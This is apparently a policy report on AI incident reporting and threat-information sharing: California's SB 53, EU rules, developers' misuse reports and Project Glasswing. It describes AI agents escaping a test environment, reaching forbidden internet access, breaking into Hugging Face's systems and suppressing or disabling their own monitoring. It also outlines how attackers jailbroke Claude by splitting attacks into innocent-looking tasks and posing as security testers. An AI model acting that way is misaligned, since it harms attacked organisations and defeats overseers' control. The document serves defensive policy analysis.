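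Arnold and Llerena think the definition puts the steps in the wrong order. To know whether it must report, a developer first has to establish whether its model was being deceptive and how much the danger has grown, which are the questions a report should help the state investigate. The developer also makes the first decision itself, and it has legal and commercial reasons to decide that no report is required.

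### Following a report through the system

One of OpenAI's teams noticed the message board and forbidden internet access around 26 May. If SB 53 had defined incidents broadly enough to cover them, the 15-day reporting deadline would have fallen around 10 June, a month before the agents broke into Hugging Face's main systems.

| Stage | Who receives the information | What a private hospital or a software maker learns |
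|---|---|---|
| Discovery, around 26 May | The developer | Nothing, unless the developer chooses to tell it |
| 24-hour notice, only for imminent danger to life or limb | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Nothing here, since the danger was not physical |
| Report, by about 10 June | Cal OES | Nothing |
| Onward transmission, if officials choose | The Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies | Nothing directly, though a federal agency could issue a warning |
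| Public-records request | Nobody, because the reports are exempt | Nothing |
| Annual summary, from 1 January 2027 | The Legislature and the Governor | Anonymised, combined information about past incidents |

Hugging Face would have known no more than the hospital. The state would have known for a month that OpenAI's agents were getting out, but the law doesn't list private companies among the parties that officials may send a report to. Officials would also have had to give strong consideration to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security before sending it to anyone. The annual summary would have come nearly seven months after the report and would not have named OpenAI.

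Public bodies have a slightly better chance of being warned. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* offers them free membership in the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, where governments exchange warnings about cyberattacks. Snow said his staff coordinate with the center, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency. A county hospital might therefore receive a warning based on the report, though SB 53 doesn't require officials to write one.

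A leaked copy of the report would not have helped much either. The law doesn't require indicators of compromise or the names of affected products, so a hospital would have had nothing to search for in its logs. JFrog got far more useful information outside the reporting system, because OpenAI told it privately about the first Artifactory flaw on 6 July.

The law also lets any member of the public report an incident to Cal OES, which may review it. Hugging Face could have filed a report on 16 July, but the form includes a question about why the incident qualifies, and Hugging Face didn't yet know whose model had attacked it.

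Much of this follows from the purpose of SB 53, which Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* is to produce evidence about AI risks so that policymakers can write better rules later. Confidential reports suit that purpose, since a developer may be franker with one office than with the public. But in the law's opening findings, the Legislature also said it wanted to alert the public to serious risks, and an anonymous yearly summary is a poor way to do that. Arnold and Llerena want governments to have the power to pass information to vulnerable companies, for example when a flaw affects software that many of them use. That would be the most useful change for outside defenders, and it wouldn't require publishing the reports.

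### Reasons for keeping the law narrow

A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to make AI companies report "every cybersecurity incident". This limit makes practical sense because AI companies lose passwords and suffer ordinary break-ins like everyone else, and a small state office that received a report of every incident could easily miss an important one.

The number of incidents could be large even if the law covered only what models do by themselves. Irreplaceable Education Fund and other plaintiffs allege that developers have investigated thousands of autonomous attacks and similar events since July. Finding such incidents also takes a lot of work. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the August hearing that the company had reviewed about 141,000 test logs after the Hugging Face break-in and found three cases in which its models had entered real organisations' systems.

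Arnold and Llerena would address this by requiring only a brief notice for a wide range of events and a full account for a few serious ones. Developers could report many events in periodic batches, and if reporting would interfere with stopping an attack, they could send a simple notice first and the details later. The present form is so short that filling it in can't take much work, but investigating an incident well enough to describe it can.

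They want the full accounts to include details such as how the developer detected the breach, how quickly it told those affected, and whether it had seen similar behaviour before. The last detail matters most in OpenAI's case. The company disclosed the warning signs from May and June on 5 August, the day after a 15-day deadline counted from 20 July would have expired. A prompt and detailed mandatory report might not have revealed them any sooner, but it would not have depended on OpenAI's willingness to disclose them.

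Trade secrecy is a weaker objection to reporting than to publishing, because SB 53 already keeps the reports from the public. A more serious objection is that reporting could discourage testing. A developer that tests its models thoroughly will find more dangerous behaviour than one that barely tests, so if it must report every finding, it has a reason to test less. Arnold and Llerena acknowledge this problem where a duty applies only to companies that carry out a risk assessment. They would set a minimum standard of testing, so that companies could not avoid reporting by skipping tests, and let companies combine and anonymise some reports.

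According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the law's sponsors also narrowed it to address opponents' concerns. They dropped independent audits, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and tightened several definitions. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, in 2024. That bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits and a means of shutting models down.

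Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. It probably would have been a better fit, since its reporting duty extended to models acting autonomously without a user's request and didn't depend on deception. But the bill also covered only incidents that increased the risk of catastrophic harm, so the hardest question in Arnold and Llerena's analysis would have come up under that bill too.

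### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold for harm, with no minimum of 50 victims or a billion dollars in damage. Companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, without undue delay. A serious incident is one that leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

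The Commission's code of practice for these companies, which OpenAI signed in 2025, sets deadlines for the first report, counted from the day the company learns that its model was involved.

| Incident | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 15 days, if it meets the definition |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights and cyberattacks | 5 days | 15 days, if it meets the definition |
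| A death | 10 days | 15 days, if it meets the definition |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days, if it meets the definition |

California can require a report within 24 hours, instead of by its usual deadline, where there is imminent physical danger. For the Hugging Face break-in, a five-day deadline counted from 20 July would have fallen on 25 July. The code also calls for much more information than California's form, including the chain of events, who was harmed and an analysis of the cause.

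It is still unclear whether OpenAI had to report the break-in to the EU. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, and the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, did go on the market that month, so a regulator would have to decide how much its involvement matters. The Commission's powers to enforce the Act against companies like OpenAI were not due to begin until 2 August 2026. SB 53, by contrast, plainly covers models that stay inside the company.

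European hospitals and software makers would not receive these reports either, because the AI Office must protect confidential information. Arnold and Llerena note that the Act allows the EU to share it with other countries under confidentiality agreements. Officials in California or Washington might then learn about an American company's incident from the EU.

### Lawsuits and proposals since August

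Both developers at the August hearing were open to changing the law. Guru suggested reconsidering the computing threshold because one of the models in Anthropic's incidents was not a frontier model. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents with smaller models.

OpenAI went further in a LinkedIn post on 21 August, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The company asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and to strengthen security throughout development. A year earlier, OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, warning Newsom that small companies often could not absorb the costs of compliance. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez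 that the new rules could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors, but might still be necessary.

Monitoring of this kind would address late discovery, which no reporting deadline can fix. The 15-day reporting period starts only when the developer discovers an incident, and OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the break-in until a week after it ended.

On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules and revived the idea of a "kill switch" from the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the resulting recommendations, which came out two months later. The state would set baseline standards, require independent testing through training and release, expand incident reporting and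 gain the authority to order an emergency shutdown. These proposals are not yet law. A longer list of reportable incidents will make little difference to outside defenders unless the state also changes who may receive the reports.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta also sought information that SB 53 hadn't produced. He opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Investigators can use a subpoena to get internal messages and test records that wouldn't fit in the short and plain statement SB 53 requires, but this one came 70 days after OpenAI had identified itself as the company involved.

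Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. According to Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, he wants a court to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them. He also argues that nobody knows the full extent of the violations because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations".

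OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that every major AI lab had identified the same problem and that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports. His reply has some merit, because Bonta supports his case partly with OpenAI's own disclosures, including its report in October that internal agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring. Other developers may conclude that saying less is safer. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that, while reporting stays voluntary, cooperative companies attract more scrutiny than uncooperative ones. A reporting duty for every developer would reduce that disadvantage.

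The non-profits' lawsuit, filed the same month, names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. It also relies on unfair competition law. If either case goes far enough, the evidence may show what OpenAI's managers knew in May and June, a question METR and Redwood had agreed not to investigate.

Members of Congress have proposed bills to regulate frontier AI, but none had become law by early December 2026. If Congress passes one that sets reporting rules, SB 53 allows Cal OES to accept those rules if they are at least as strict as its own, and developers may then follow them instead. The federal rules don't have to require reports to California, so the state could depend on the federal government to tell it about incidents at companies based in San Francisco.

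## Reports of misuse and the bodies that share them

AI developers also disclose some misuse voluntarily. Several publish threat reports about people they have caught using their models for crime, espionage or propaganda. One of the most disputed is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025).

Anthropic had detected the campaign in mid-September and blamed a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Anthropic's model, Claude, against roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions but didn't name the victims.

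The attackers built a framework around Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes programs and runs commands. The framework split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, so that each request looked legitimate on its own. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for real security firms and were testing defences. Claude then found flaws, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to spies. It also sometimes made things up, including credentials that did not work.

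Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work by itself, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes on it. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes on it. Even with the longest human time and the shortest machine time, people account for about 14% of the total time in each example. That fits the estimate, but minutes are a poor measure of who did the important work, because approving a break-in takes little time.

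Outsiders couldn't check any of this. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) covered doubts about how automated the attack was. Some critics called Anthropic's report "made up", according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025).

### The missing indicators

According to CyberScoop, the British security researcher Kevin Beaumont made the more practical complaint that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, and added that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf". A security consultant who posts as Kostas T called the report "90% Flex 10% Value", according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*.

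A bank that read the report learned that someone had used Claude to attack financial institutions, but it could not find out whether it was one of those attacked. The table sorts the kinds of detail a threat report can contain by who could use them.

| Detail | Can another organisation use it to check its systems? | Does it help imitators? | In the November 2025 report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses of the attackers' servers | Yes, by searching its logs | Hardly | No |
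| Fingerprints of the attackers' files | Yes, until the attackers change the files | Hardly | No |
| Dates of the attacks | Yes, they narrow the search | No | Only roughly |
| Speed of the attackers' requests | Somewhat, since activity too fast for a person can raise an alarm | No | Yes |
| Wording that got past Claude's refusals | No, though other AI developers can test their own models with it | Yes | Only in outline |
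| Code of the attack framework | A little, for writing detection rules | Yes, a great deal | Only in outline |

Addresses, fingerprints and dates are the safest details to publish, because an imitator has little use for another attacker's servers. Publishing them shows the attackers what investigators have found, but these attackers already knew that Anthropic had caught them because it had banned their accounts.

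Anthropic didn't explain the omission. The attackers relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools, so there may have been few distinctive files to fingerprint. But they also ran their own machines, which had network addresses, to issue commands and receive signals that an attack had worked.

The omission probably mattered less to the 30 or so known targets. Anthropic wrote that it notified affected organisations "as appropriate", which presumably included at least the confirmed victims, and a private message is more useful to them than a public list. Any organisations that the same group had attacked without Claude needed a list most, because Anthropic couldn't know to notify them. Beaumont's other point also weakens his first a little, because if the techniques were so ordinary, existing detection rules should have caught some of the activity.

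The research firm Forrester defended the developers in *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem*. It conceded that such reports are partly marketing, but argued that only model providers could have produced this evidence and that critics shouldn't expect them to write like the best security companies. This is a good defence of publishing the general warning, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic left out a list of addresses.

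Anthropic has since published such lists in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which appeared in September, ten months after the disputed report, and includes indicators for several groups. The indicators for people linked to ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands payment, include network addresses, the identifiers of groups on the messaging service Telegram and the places where stolen data went. Anthropic also wrote that the methods of the 2025 campaign had spread to every class of attacker it had investigated.

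The later report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, so some of the indicators may have been months old when most defenders first saw them. Anthropic had shared information earlier with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", but a hospital can learn little from that phrase about whether it would have been among them.

Old indicators are also losing some of their value. In the September report, one group that Anthropic linked to Russian espionage had AI agents monitor whether security products recognised its malicious software. When one did, the agents rewrote the software until the product no longer recognised it. A fingerprint of the old version won't identify the new one, but a ministry can still use it to check whether the group got in last spring.

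### What developers and victims each see

A developer's records contain the attacker's prompts, the model's answers and the account that paid for them. These records can also reveal a pattern across victims. In the September report, Anthropic described a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, using similar techniques each time. Anthropic could see the whole series of attacks, which none of the companies could see on its own.

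Only the victim can establish what the attacker reached, what it changed and whether the attacker is still in the system. Claude made false claims during the 2025 campaign, so if a developer's logs show the model reporting that it stole an administrator's password, the victim has to confirm that the password was real. Anthropic also found signs that the Chinese group had handed its access to other teams. If those teams worked without Claude, Anthropic's records would not cover what they did.

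The account records can also mislead. People linked to ShinyHunters stole a customer's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The developer saw that activity under the name of the key's owner, who was a victim. Once the owner noticed the theft, it could have told the developer which requests weren't its own.

Combining the two kinds of record works better. Google's threat researchers compare records of how people use its Gemini models with evidence from real break-ins, according to *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, an essay in the newsletter *Attack Surface AI*. Few developers have a large security business of their own, so most would need another company's help to do this. In July, Microsoft published part of the evidence on the Russian group's theft of data through hotel Wi-Fi, and Anthropic published another part in September.

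When attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer can't see how they use it, because their prompts never reach the company. According to the essay, attackers are likely to move to such models if they become about as cost-effective as commercial services, if safeguards on commercial services become too strict, or if most attacks don't need the best models. Stricter safeguards could therefore stop some attackers but leave developers knowing less about the rest. An attacker can also divide the work among commercial models from several developers, so that each developer sees only part of it.

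Defenders would then depend more on victims' evidence, which is scarce. The essay cites a US Justice Department finding that only 15% of cybercrime reaches the police, and many victims never investigate closely enough to learn whether AI was involved. The essay recommends more research into recognising AI from the traces it leaves, including decoy systems that attract AI agents and record what they do.

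### Sharing among the largest developers

The Frontier Model Forum runs the most developed channel. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information they wouldn't publish. The exchange is limited to member companies, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI and the Chinese companies that make many of the leading open-weight models are not members.

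The agreement covers ways of defeating a model's safeguards, attempts to access or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. By February 2026 members had exchanged security flaws and collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards), according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum says this has improved members' safeguards, but it doesn't disclose in its public updates how many items they shared or who supplied them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of an index that compares developers' safety practices, called the details of how the agreement is implemented and used "unclear".

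Through the agreement, Google or OpenAI could learn the false story that worked on Claude in the 2025 espionage campaign and test whether it also works on their models. But the agreement deals with threats *to* AI models, so the addresses of servers that attacked a chemical company don't clearly fall within its scope. Members may use what they receive only for specified purposes related to making frontier AI safer. It is therefore unclear whether Amazon, Google and Microsoft could use the information to protect the many organisations that buy their computing services.

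The agreement also leaves each member to decide what to share. The Forum lists model autonomy among the capabilities of concern, so OpenAI could have used the agreement in May 2026 to tell the other members that its agents were leaving each other notes and reaching the internet. Anthropic searched its test logs only after the Hugging Face break-in, so if members did share a warning through the Forum in May or June, it doesn't seem to have prompted that search.

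In February, the Forum planned to try sharing information with other frontier developers and to build channels to governments. Its May issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, still described both as future work. Hospitals receive nothing directly from the agreement, though they may benefit if the members' models become harder to misuse.

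### The planned American center and its rivals

Hospitals and local governments in the United States already belong to information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), through which organisations in one sector exchange warnings in confidence. In its AI Action Plan of summer 2025, the Trump administration proposed an AI-ISAC to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure, such as banks, hospitals and power companies. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would be the first ISAC not tied to one sector.

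The Department of Homeland Security was to set up the AI information-sharing center with the Commerce Department's AI testing center and the White House's cyber office. In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior official at the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The center seems not to have launched by November. Companies could still send warnings through CISA's voluntary procedure for sharing information about AI incidents, published in January 2025 (CISA, 2025).

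An AI-ISAC for banks and hospitals would bring together organisations that use AI or face attacks from people who do. It would be much more useful if developers joined too, since they hold the prompts and account records. The advocacy group ARI (2026) wants the government to designate AI itself as critical infrastructure, with its own means of sharing information. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes the proposal, under which CISA would be the lead agency. The essay on visibility instead proposes an "Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange", which would combine signals from model providers, cloud companies and others whose systems AI agents run on.

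Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a House subcommittee that strengthening existing trusted channels would be faster and more effective than creating new institutions (Meserole 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). He is probably right about speed, given how little had come of the AI-ISAC by then. A small hospital is also more likely to read a warning from the health sector's ISAC than to join another body. But the existing centers can't pass on what developers don't send them. A developer could do a lot of good by sending each sector's ISAC the addresses and dates from its investigations, without the prompts.

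The government has meanwhile set up bodies that deal with software flaws rather than reports of misuse. In July 2026 it created a coordination group of AI developers, including some that release open models, and providers of essential services. Its members share flaws that AI systems have found, according to *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (Rozen and Acharya, 2026). This could prevent many attacks, but a power company can't learn from a list of flaws who has been using AI against it. Gold Eagle, a White House clearinghouse, also handles flaws. In late July the government had not yet explained how companies could take part or what confidentiality they would have, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

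| Channel | Members | What they share | Legal protection | What a small hospital receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Six large developers | Jailbreaks, threats to models, dangerous capabilities | The members' own legal arrangements | Nothing directly |
| AI-ISAC (planned) | Not settled | AI security threats | Not settled | Perhaps warnings, if it opens |
| Gold Eagle | Federal agencies, infrastructure companies, open-source partners | Software flaws | No rules published by late July 2026 | Unclear |
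| Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange (proposed) | Model providers, cloud companies, others that run systems for agents | Signs of attacks by AI agents | Not settled | Not settled |

A White House AI task force may eventually connect developers with the organisations that attackers target. On 12 November it discussed standards for how developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, and ways to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). But the government has left CISA out of its public discussions of the task force. Without the agency, the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators, experts told Geller in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026).

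Some small defenders have received tools instead of information. In September the nonprofit Center for Internet Security announced a trial in which state and local governments use OpenAI's technology to find weaknesses in their systems and decide which to fix first. Many local governments have fewer than five dedicated security staff, according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026). For them, a tool that ranks the most urgent work may be more useful than more alerts. It could help even more if it also drew on what OpenAI knows about current attacks.

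### Why companies hold back

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets American companies exchange signs of attacks and defensive measures with each other and with the government, and shields them from liability for certain kinds of sharing. The law expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want an extension through 2035. Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, insists that a long renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

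Legal protection for sharing threat information has already weakened elsewhere. The Department of Homeland Security revived a council where companies and officials discuss threats to infrastructure, but without the liability protection its predecessor offered. Errol Weiss, chief security officer of the health sector's ISAC, said industry leaders had relied on that protection to speak candidly, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

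AI developers fear that a voluntary warning could become evidence against them. The Frontier Model Forum argues in its issue brief that taking part in a sharing scheme should not trigger a legal duty to report, because companies would share less if it did. This argument is reasonable for early warning signs and near misses, which may never amount to a reportable incident, but it would be a poor reason to excuse a developer from reporting a serious incident.

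California's 15-day reporting deadline illustrates the conflict, because a developer's message to rivals would be dated proof of when it knew about an incident. Lawmakers could bar the use of such messages as evidence while keeping the duty to report. They could also separate information sharing from regulation. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine case studies from safety-critical industries and compares systems run by regulators with those run by agencies that don't regulate.

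Antitrust law complicates sharing because the Forum's members compete with each other. Test results on a dangerous capability could show a rival how far ahead a company is, and regular private meetings among six market leaders would attract suspicion anyway. To address this, the Forum limits how members may use shared information. Meserole also asked Congress for clear guidance on what companies can share under antitrust and export-control law. The antitrust concern is much weaker for indicators of compromise, since the address of a criminal's server reveals almost nothing about a competitor's product.

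Customer privacy is a better reason for withholding prompts. An attacker's conversation with a model can contain passwords, medical records or other data the attacker has just stolen, so a developer that shared the full record would spread that data further. Account details can also incriminate an innocent customer whose key someone has stolen. Developers can avoid most of these problems by extracting the addresses, dates and techniques and giving each victim only the part that concerns it. That takes skilled work and is harder to do quickly.

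Attackers also try to read what defenders tell each other. Anthropic found that one of the ShinyHunters operators appeared to be collecting reports from HackerOne, a service through which researchers tell companies about security flaws, to prepare attacks on particular targets. An exchange with thousands of members would attract attackers, and its reports would be hard to keep secret. It could still circulate indicators widely, since they are of little use to imitators, and share working jailbreaks only with the few developers that can fix them.

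Finally, some members may take information without giving any. This is a problem among rival developers because a company that reports its own failures risks embarrassment while its competitors benefit from the information. The Forum could discourage this by publishing how much each member contributes, even if the contributions stay secret.

Hospitals and local governments have few discoveries of their own to offer the bodies that share misuse reports. But when someone attacks them, their logs hold evidence that developers can't see, which weakens the objection to admitting them. A hospital that receives a list of an attacker's network addresses and finds one in its logs can tell the developer what the attacker did next.

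## Project Glasswing: early access for selected defenders

Differential access, which gives defenders a capability first, can help them before attacks begin, whereas a list of an attacker's network addresses helps a hospital only afterwards. Anthropic used this approach in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had trained that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave the model to roughly 50 organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing instead of releasing it.

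### Three ways to share a dangerous capability

The differential-access framework dates from 2025, the year before Glasswing, and gives developers three approaches. Under *promote access*, a developer opens a capability to everyone or encourages defenders to adopt it, for instance with early access or money. This suits modest capabilities, especially ones that open-weight models already match. Under *manage access*, the developer checks who its users are, controls which functions each can use and watches for misuse. Under *deny by default*, it gives access only to a few strictly vetted defenders. This suits capabilities that would give an ordinary criminal the power of a state's hackers.

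There is no sharp line between the approaches, and even the strictest should let at least some defenders benefit. Refusing everyone access doesn't keep a capability from attackers for long, because they can wait for open-weight models to catch up, steal the model or, if they are a state, build their own. Defenders who never had access would then be unprepared for attacks that use it.

To choose an approach, a developer first tests what its model can do, for defence as well as attack, and estimates what others could build on it. It then sets a goal, such as removing flaws from widely used open-source software, which determines which defenders matter most. Next it judges each candidate's maturity (whether the organisation can use the capability well and keep it safe) and criticality (how much everyone else depends on it). Finally, it chooses an approach and works out the controls. Defenders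 generally need to be more mature to get access to more dangerous models.

This rule works well for the maker of an operating system, which is mature and critical. A hospital or water company is often critical but not mature, so it needs the help but can't safely handle the model. The framework includes a scheme that would suit such organisations, in which a government or developer keeps the model to itself, runs simulated attacks on their behalf, and shares only the findings with them.

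### How Glasswing worked

Anthropic announced the programme on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic itself. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, but Anthropic didn't name them. Members could use the model to search their own and open-source software for flaws. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits to pay for this, and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

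The company said it had no plans to release Mythos Preview generally. It first wanted safeguards that could reliably block the model's most dangerous output. By June, it did not have such safeguards and knew of no other developer that did.

On 2 June, Anthropic announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, including organisations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Each had to meet security requirements before starting. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people, a figure that quantifies the framework's idea of criticality. Glasswing thus began close to deny by default and shifted towards managed access. In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into the Specialized Access tier of a larger programme for verified security professionals.

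Starting with large software makers made sense because they are few enough to keep a secret, and because when Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, every hospital that installs the update benefits.

The secrecy about the other members is harder to judge. A hospital can't find out whether the company that makes its patient-record software has used Mythos Preview to search it for vulnerabilities. A full list might help attackers who want to steal someone's access to the model, but Anthropic had already named the launch partners, who are almost as attractive as targets.

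### Outside tests of the model

Anthropic said the flaws Mythos Preview had found included a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, independently tested Mythos Preview. Some of its tasks require a model to break into a small target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of the expert-level tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. No model could complete any of these before April 2025.

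AISI also tested Mythos Preview on a simulated company network, where a full takeover needs 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the takeover, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6 averaged 16.

The simulated network had no defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it access. Many hospitals and town councils may have networks like this. The model got stuck in a second simulation, built around industrial equipment. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version completed that simulation in 3 of 10 attempts and the original company network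 in 6 of 10.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen hacking tests into one scale and estimates that Mythos Preview is about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. But most of these tests measure exploit development, in which a model gets a description of a known flaw and has to write code that uses it to break in.

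Epoch AI found much less evidence of an advance in discovering flaws. The model found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no sign that it did better than the AI tools the maintainers had used before. Mozilla, however, rated it as good as elite security researchers.

This distinction affects how useful the restriction was, because an attacker needs an exploit to break in, whereas a defender mostly needs to find and fix flaws. Skill with exploits still helps the defender somewhat, since a working attack proves a flaw is real and saves people from checking false alarms.

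### Mosk's study of the results

The best evidence on what members achieved comes from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), published in November. It used public records of software flaws to compare companies with and without access. Most disclosed flaws are listed in an international catalogue, the CVE List, with an identifier, a date, the affected products and often the finder's name. Mosk collected all 176,384 flaws that entered the catalogue between January 2024 and October 2026, plus 720 that appeared only in China's national database, and used two other catalogues to identify which flaws attackers had exploited.

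The companies with access were the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. Mosk compared them mainly with 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei and Lenovo to small router makers. Anthropic has barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025, so none of these firms could have joined.

The comparison covers the six months before the launch and the six months after it, and uses this equation:

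log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access

N is the number of flaws in a firm's products that became public in a month. The firm effect accounts for lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft always disclosing more than a small router maker, and the month effect accounts for changes that affected every firm at once. β is the extra growth in disclosures at firms with access, which Mosk estimated at 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.2, members disclosed roughly 120% more flaws than they would have if their disclosures had grown like those of the Chinese firms. Members had averaged 29 a month each before the launch, so the increase is about 36 per company per month.

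Mosk also compared members with 26 large companies outside China, such as Oracle, Intel and Adobe. For disclosures, the comparison runs only up to May, because some of these companies may have joined Glasswing in June.

| Outcome at companies with access | Compared with Chinese firms | Compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed | Up about 120% | Up about 40% |
| High-impact flaws disclosed | Up about 150% | Not reported |
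| Share exploited within one month | Down about two thirds | No clear change |
| Share exploited within three months | No clear change | Down about two thirds |
| Number exploited within three months | Too few Chinese cases | No clear change |

High-impact flaws, which allow more damage than the median flaw, rose the most, and those that an attacker can exploit over the internet without a password roughly doubled.

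Before getting access, the average member published about 4 flaws a month that its own staff had found, compared with 32 afterward. The increase also does not appear to come from companies releasing a backlog of old findings. That would have raised the median time between reserving an identifier for a flaw and publishing it, which instead fell from 75 days to 22.

Finding more flaws didn't visibly slow down repairs. Mosk followed 658 flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to software makers. Glasswing members fixed these about as fast as before relative to other makers, and the results rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Organisations that distribute versions of Linux still shipped the median fix within a day. But both measures cover only fixed and disclosed flaws, and members had found far more flaws than those.

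The programme also changed where outside researchers looked for flaws. Mosk followed 7,237 people and teams who didn't work for a member and had been credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024. Those who had worked only on members' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch, relative to researchers who had never worked on it, and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese companies' software. This shift could help defenders outside Glasswing, because experienced people moved to code that Mythos Preview hadn't searched.

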